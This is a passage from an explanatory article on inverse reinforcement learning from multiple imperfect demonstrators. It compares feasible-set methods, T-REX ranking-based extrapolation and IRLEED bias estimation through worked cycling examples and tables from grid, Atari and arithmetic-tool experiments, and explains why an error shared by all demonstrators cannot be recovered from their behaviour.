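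The second theorem is meant for people with complementary skills. It uses the fact that a demonstrator's loss under any reward is the ideal policy's loss plus the ideal policy's lead over the demonstrator:

$$L_r(\pi_k) = L_r(\pi^*) + \bigl[J(\pi^*;r) - J(\pi_k;r)\bigr]$$

Suppose that under a false reward the ideal policy loses more than $\delta$ but still outperforms demonstrator $k$ by at least $\varepsilon_k - \delta$. Then $k$ loses more than her limit $\varepsilon_k$, so the method rejects that reward. To guarantee this margin, the theorem compares each false reward with a reward $r'$ under which the ideal policy is optimal and $k$'s loss is between $\varepsilon_k - \delta$ and $\varepsilon_k$. The ideal policy must outperform $k$ by more under the false reward than under $r'$. If some demonstrator meets this condition for every false reward under which the ideal policy loses more than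 $\delta$, the gap is at most $\delta$.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. It fails for any false reward given only for something the ideal rider never does, because she earns nothing under that reward and so can't be ahead of anyone. The theorem can therefore guarantee a small gap only where the ideal rider would lose little under such rewards. For a single choice between paths, she could lose the maximum possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

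The gap also cannot reach zero while every declared limit is above zero. With $x = y = -0.1$, Anna and Ben each lose 0.1 and Cleo loses 0.15, so this reward passes all three tests, but a machine maximising it would still take the wrong turn at both forks. The same is true of any false reward if the differences it makes are small enough. Fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't prevent this, because an equal amount added to every action's reward can make up most of that size. Exact recovery therefore still needs an optimal demonstrator, meaning one with a limit of zero.

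### Choosing one reward

A reward that gives everything the same value, like the all-zero reward, always fits the demonstrations. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximizes the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy. The analyst has to know, or assume, that this baseline is much worse than the demonstrators.

With Anna and Ben alone, comparing them with a baseline rider who takes the towpath and the high street recovers the true reward, because their average lead over this rider, $(x+y)/2$, is largest there. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random baseline where no natural one exists, but it would fail here. A rider who tosses a coin at each fork earns exactly as much as Anna and Ben do on average, whatever $x$ and $y$ are, so the comparison gives no information about the reward.

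The analyst may not know the limits on the demonstrators' losses either. In that case, the paper recommends starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This monitoring requires some other evidence of what good performance is.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. Each demonstrator took the best route available using only the portals it knew about. In one version, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second knew about two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator that knew about all 20. In the other version, each demonstrator knew about just one portal, a different one for each. The learner received 100 trajectories from each demonstrator.

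The table shows how much the ideal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better. The comparison method is maximum entropy IRL with the same level of randomness assumed for every demonstrator.

| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing knowledge | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
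| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

No demonstrator in the last two rows is close to optimal. Nineteen of the 20 ignore any given portal, so a method that fits the pooled behaviour learns to ignore it too. The feasible-set method checks each demonstrator separately, so the other 19 can't override the one who knows the portal. In the paper's simpler example, one rider nearly always makes the better of two choices and the others always make the worse one. If the maximum entropy model assumes that all riders are equally random, three bad riders are enough to reverse its answer.

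The experimenters set every limit to 0.1, whether the demonstrator knew one portal or all 20, so they didn't test the benefit of accurate limits. Even a flat reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The selection rule avoids flat rewards, but the experimenters didn't report how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs.

The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer called up to five tools in sequence, such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline wrote "unknown" in place of every tool. The experiment tested whether the model scored a correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool.

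With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The average was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy and 50% for guessing. The baseline was particularly helpful here because it was wrong at every step. The experiment tested only scoring, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on these scores would use the tools correctly.

### Beyond the best demonstration

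If somebody can rank the demonstrations, the learner can look for what improves from worse ones to better ones. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call their method T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total along a recording. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \ln \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

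over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. The loss falls as the better recording's total rises above the other's. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

Suppose three rides, ranked from worst to best, contain three splashes, two and one. Matching the riders' average feature counts would produce two splashes per ride. T-REX gives splashes a negative weight, so a machine maximising the reward tries to avoid them altogether, which none of the riders managed.

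In the main Atari tests, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings per game from partly trained computer players and ranked them by the real game score, which the learner couldn't see. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The researchers then replaced the true rankings with the majority judgments of online workers who compared pairs of videos. The table shows five of the games, with scores from the best of three training runs.

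| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |

With the workers' rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated wrong rankings in up to about 15% of pairs. It even did well when the demonstrations were ranked only by when the player made them during training, since later attempts are usually better.

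Extrapolation goes wrong when the network learns to reward something that improved along with the ranking but isn't the goal. If the better-ranked cyclists also ride faster, the learner may reward speed, and nothing in their rides shows where going faster stops being better. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, it poorly predicted the real scores of better play, and the high score came from a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right. T-REX also failed with novice human recordings of Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, require navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

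A ranking also needs a clear order, which Anna and Ben don't have because they are equally good. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which a ranking method rates the best action as worthless although one demonstrator always takes it. But their case compares the other demonstrators only with the worst one. If we add the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones, the same loss function gives the right answer.

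### Estimating each demonstrator's bias

IRLEED, the method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, needs neither rankings nor declared limits. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ acts on the true reward weights $\theta$ plus a personal bias $b_i$, with Boltzmann noise:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto e^{\beta_i Q_{\theta+b_i}(s,a)}$$

The program estimates $\theta$ and every $b_i$ and $\beta_i$ together. Demonstrators with a higher $\beta_i$, who choose more consistently, have more influence on $\theta$.

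Only the sum $\theta + b_i$ affects behaviour. Suppose three riders act as if their weights on water were −8, −11 and −14. The true weight might be −11, with biases of +3, 0 and −3, or it might be −16, with biases of +8, +5 and +2. Both explanations predict the same rides. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best-fitting $\theta$ isn't unique, so they can't guarantee recovering the true one.

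To stop the biases from explaining everything, they penalise large biases in their neural-network version. If the $\beta_i$ are known and the penalty is the sum of the squared biases, the best choice is the average, −11. This amounts to assuming that people's biases cancel out across the group. The assumption was roughly true in the gridworld tests, because the experimenters drew the biases from a distribution centred on zero.

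Under those conditions, IRLEED improved on maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3% across 121 combinations of bias and randomness. On Lunar Lander with noisy, biased demonstrators, its policy achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, compared with 0.68 times for IQ, a standard method. With combined computer and human recordings of Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 points and IQ scored 755. Only the gridworld tests checked whether the inferred reward was correct.

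Even independent biases can hide the best choice. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider teachers who each choose perfectly for their own slightly altered version of a shared reward. The paper constructs two shared rewards with different best actions. Under either reward, a third of the teachers choose each of three actions. Because perfect choosers reveal only their favourite action, an analyst couldn't tell the two rewards apart even with infinitely many teachers.

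Results are better in a restricted setting with one state, random differences of known size centred on zero, and a best action that the data can identify. In that setting, Noothigattu and colleagues could recover the best of three actions from 500 simulated teachers, even when it wasn't the most popular choice.

### An error that everybody makes

Suppose rider $i$ acts on $r + c + b_i$, where $r$ is what she really wants, $c$ is an error that everybody shares and $b_i$ is her own error. A second group of riders who really want $r + c$ and have only the personal errors $b_i$ would behave identically. A program given only their rides must return the same answer for both groups, so it is wrong about at least one.

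Adding riders can make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate, because averaging reduces the riders' personal errors but not the error they share. Suppose the true weight on water is −16, the shared error is +5 and the personal errors have a standard deviation of 3. The average of nine riders is about −11, give or take 1. With 900 riders it is still about −11, but give or take only 0.1.

Rankings don't reveal the shared error either. If all the riders believe that gravel punctures tyres, every ride goes through the puddle once. The puddle then adds the same amount to both totals in every pair, so T-REX's loss doesn't depend on the puddle's weight.

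The feasible set has the same problem, as a reward function from one of Kim and colleagues' proofs shows. It assigns the same positive value to everything that any demonstrator did and zero to everything else. Every demonstrator is optimal under this function, so even the tightest declared limit cannot exclude it. If nobody rides on the gravel, it rewards riding through the puddle but not riding on the gravel. Selecting a reward function by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline can make the error worse. If random riders go through the puddle half the time and the demonstrators always do, rewarding the puddle increases the demonstrators' lead over the random riders.

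One rider who tries the gravel would break the pattern, unless neighbours who believe the rumour rank her last or set a limit on her loss that is too loose to rule anything out. The main Atari tests avoided this problem by taking the rankings from the real game score, so the players' mistakes didn't bias them.
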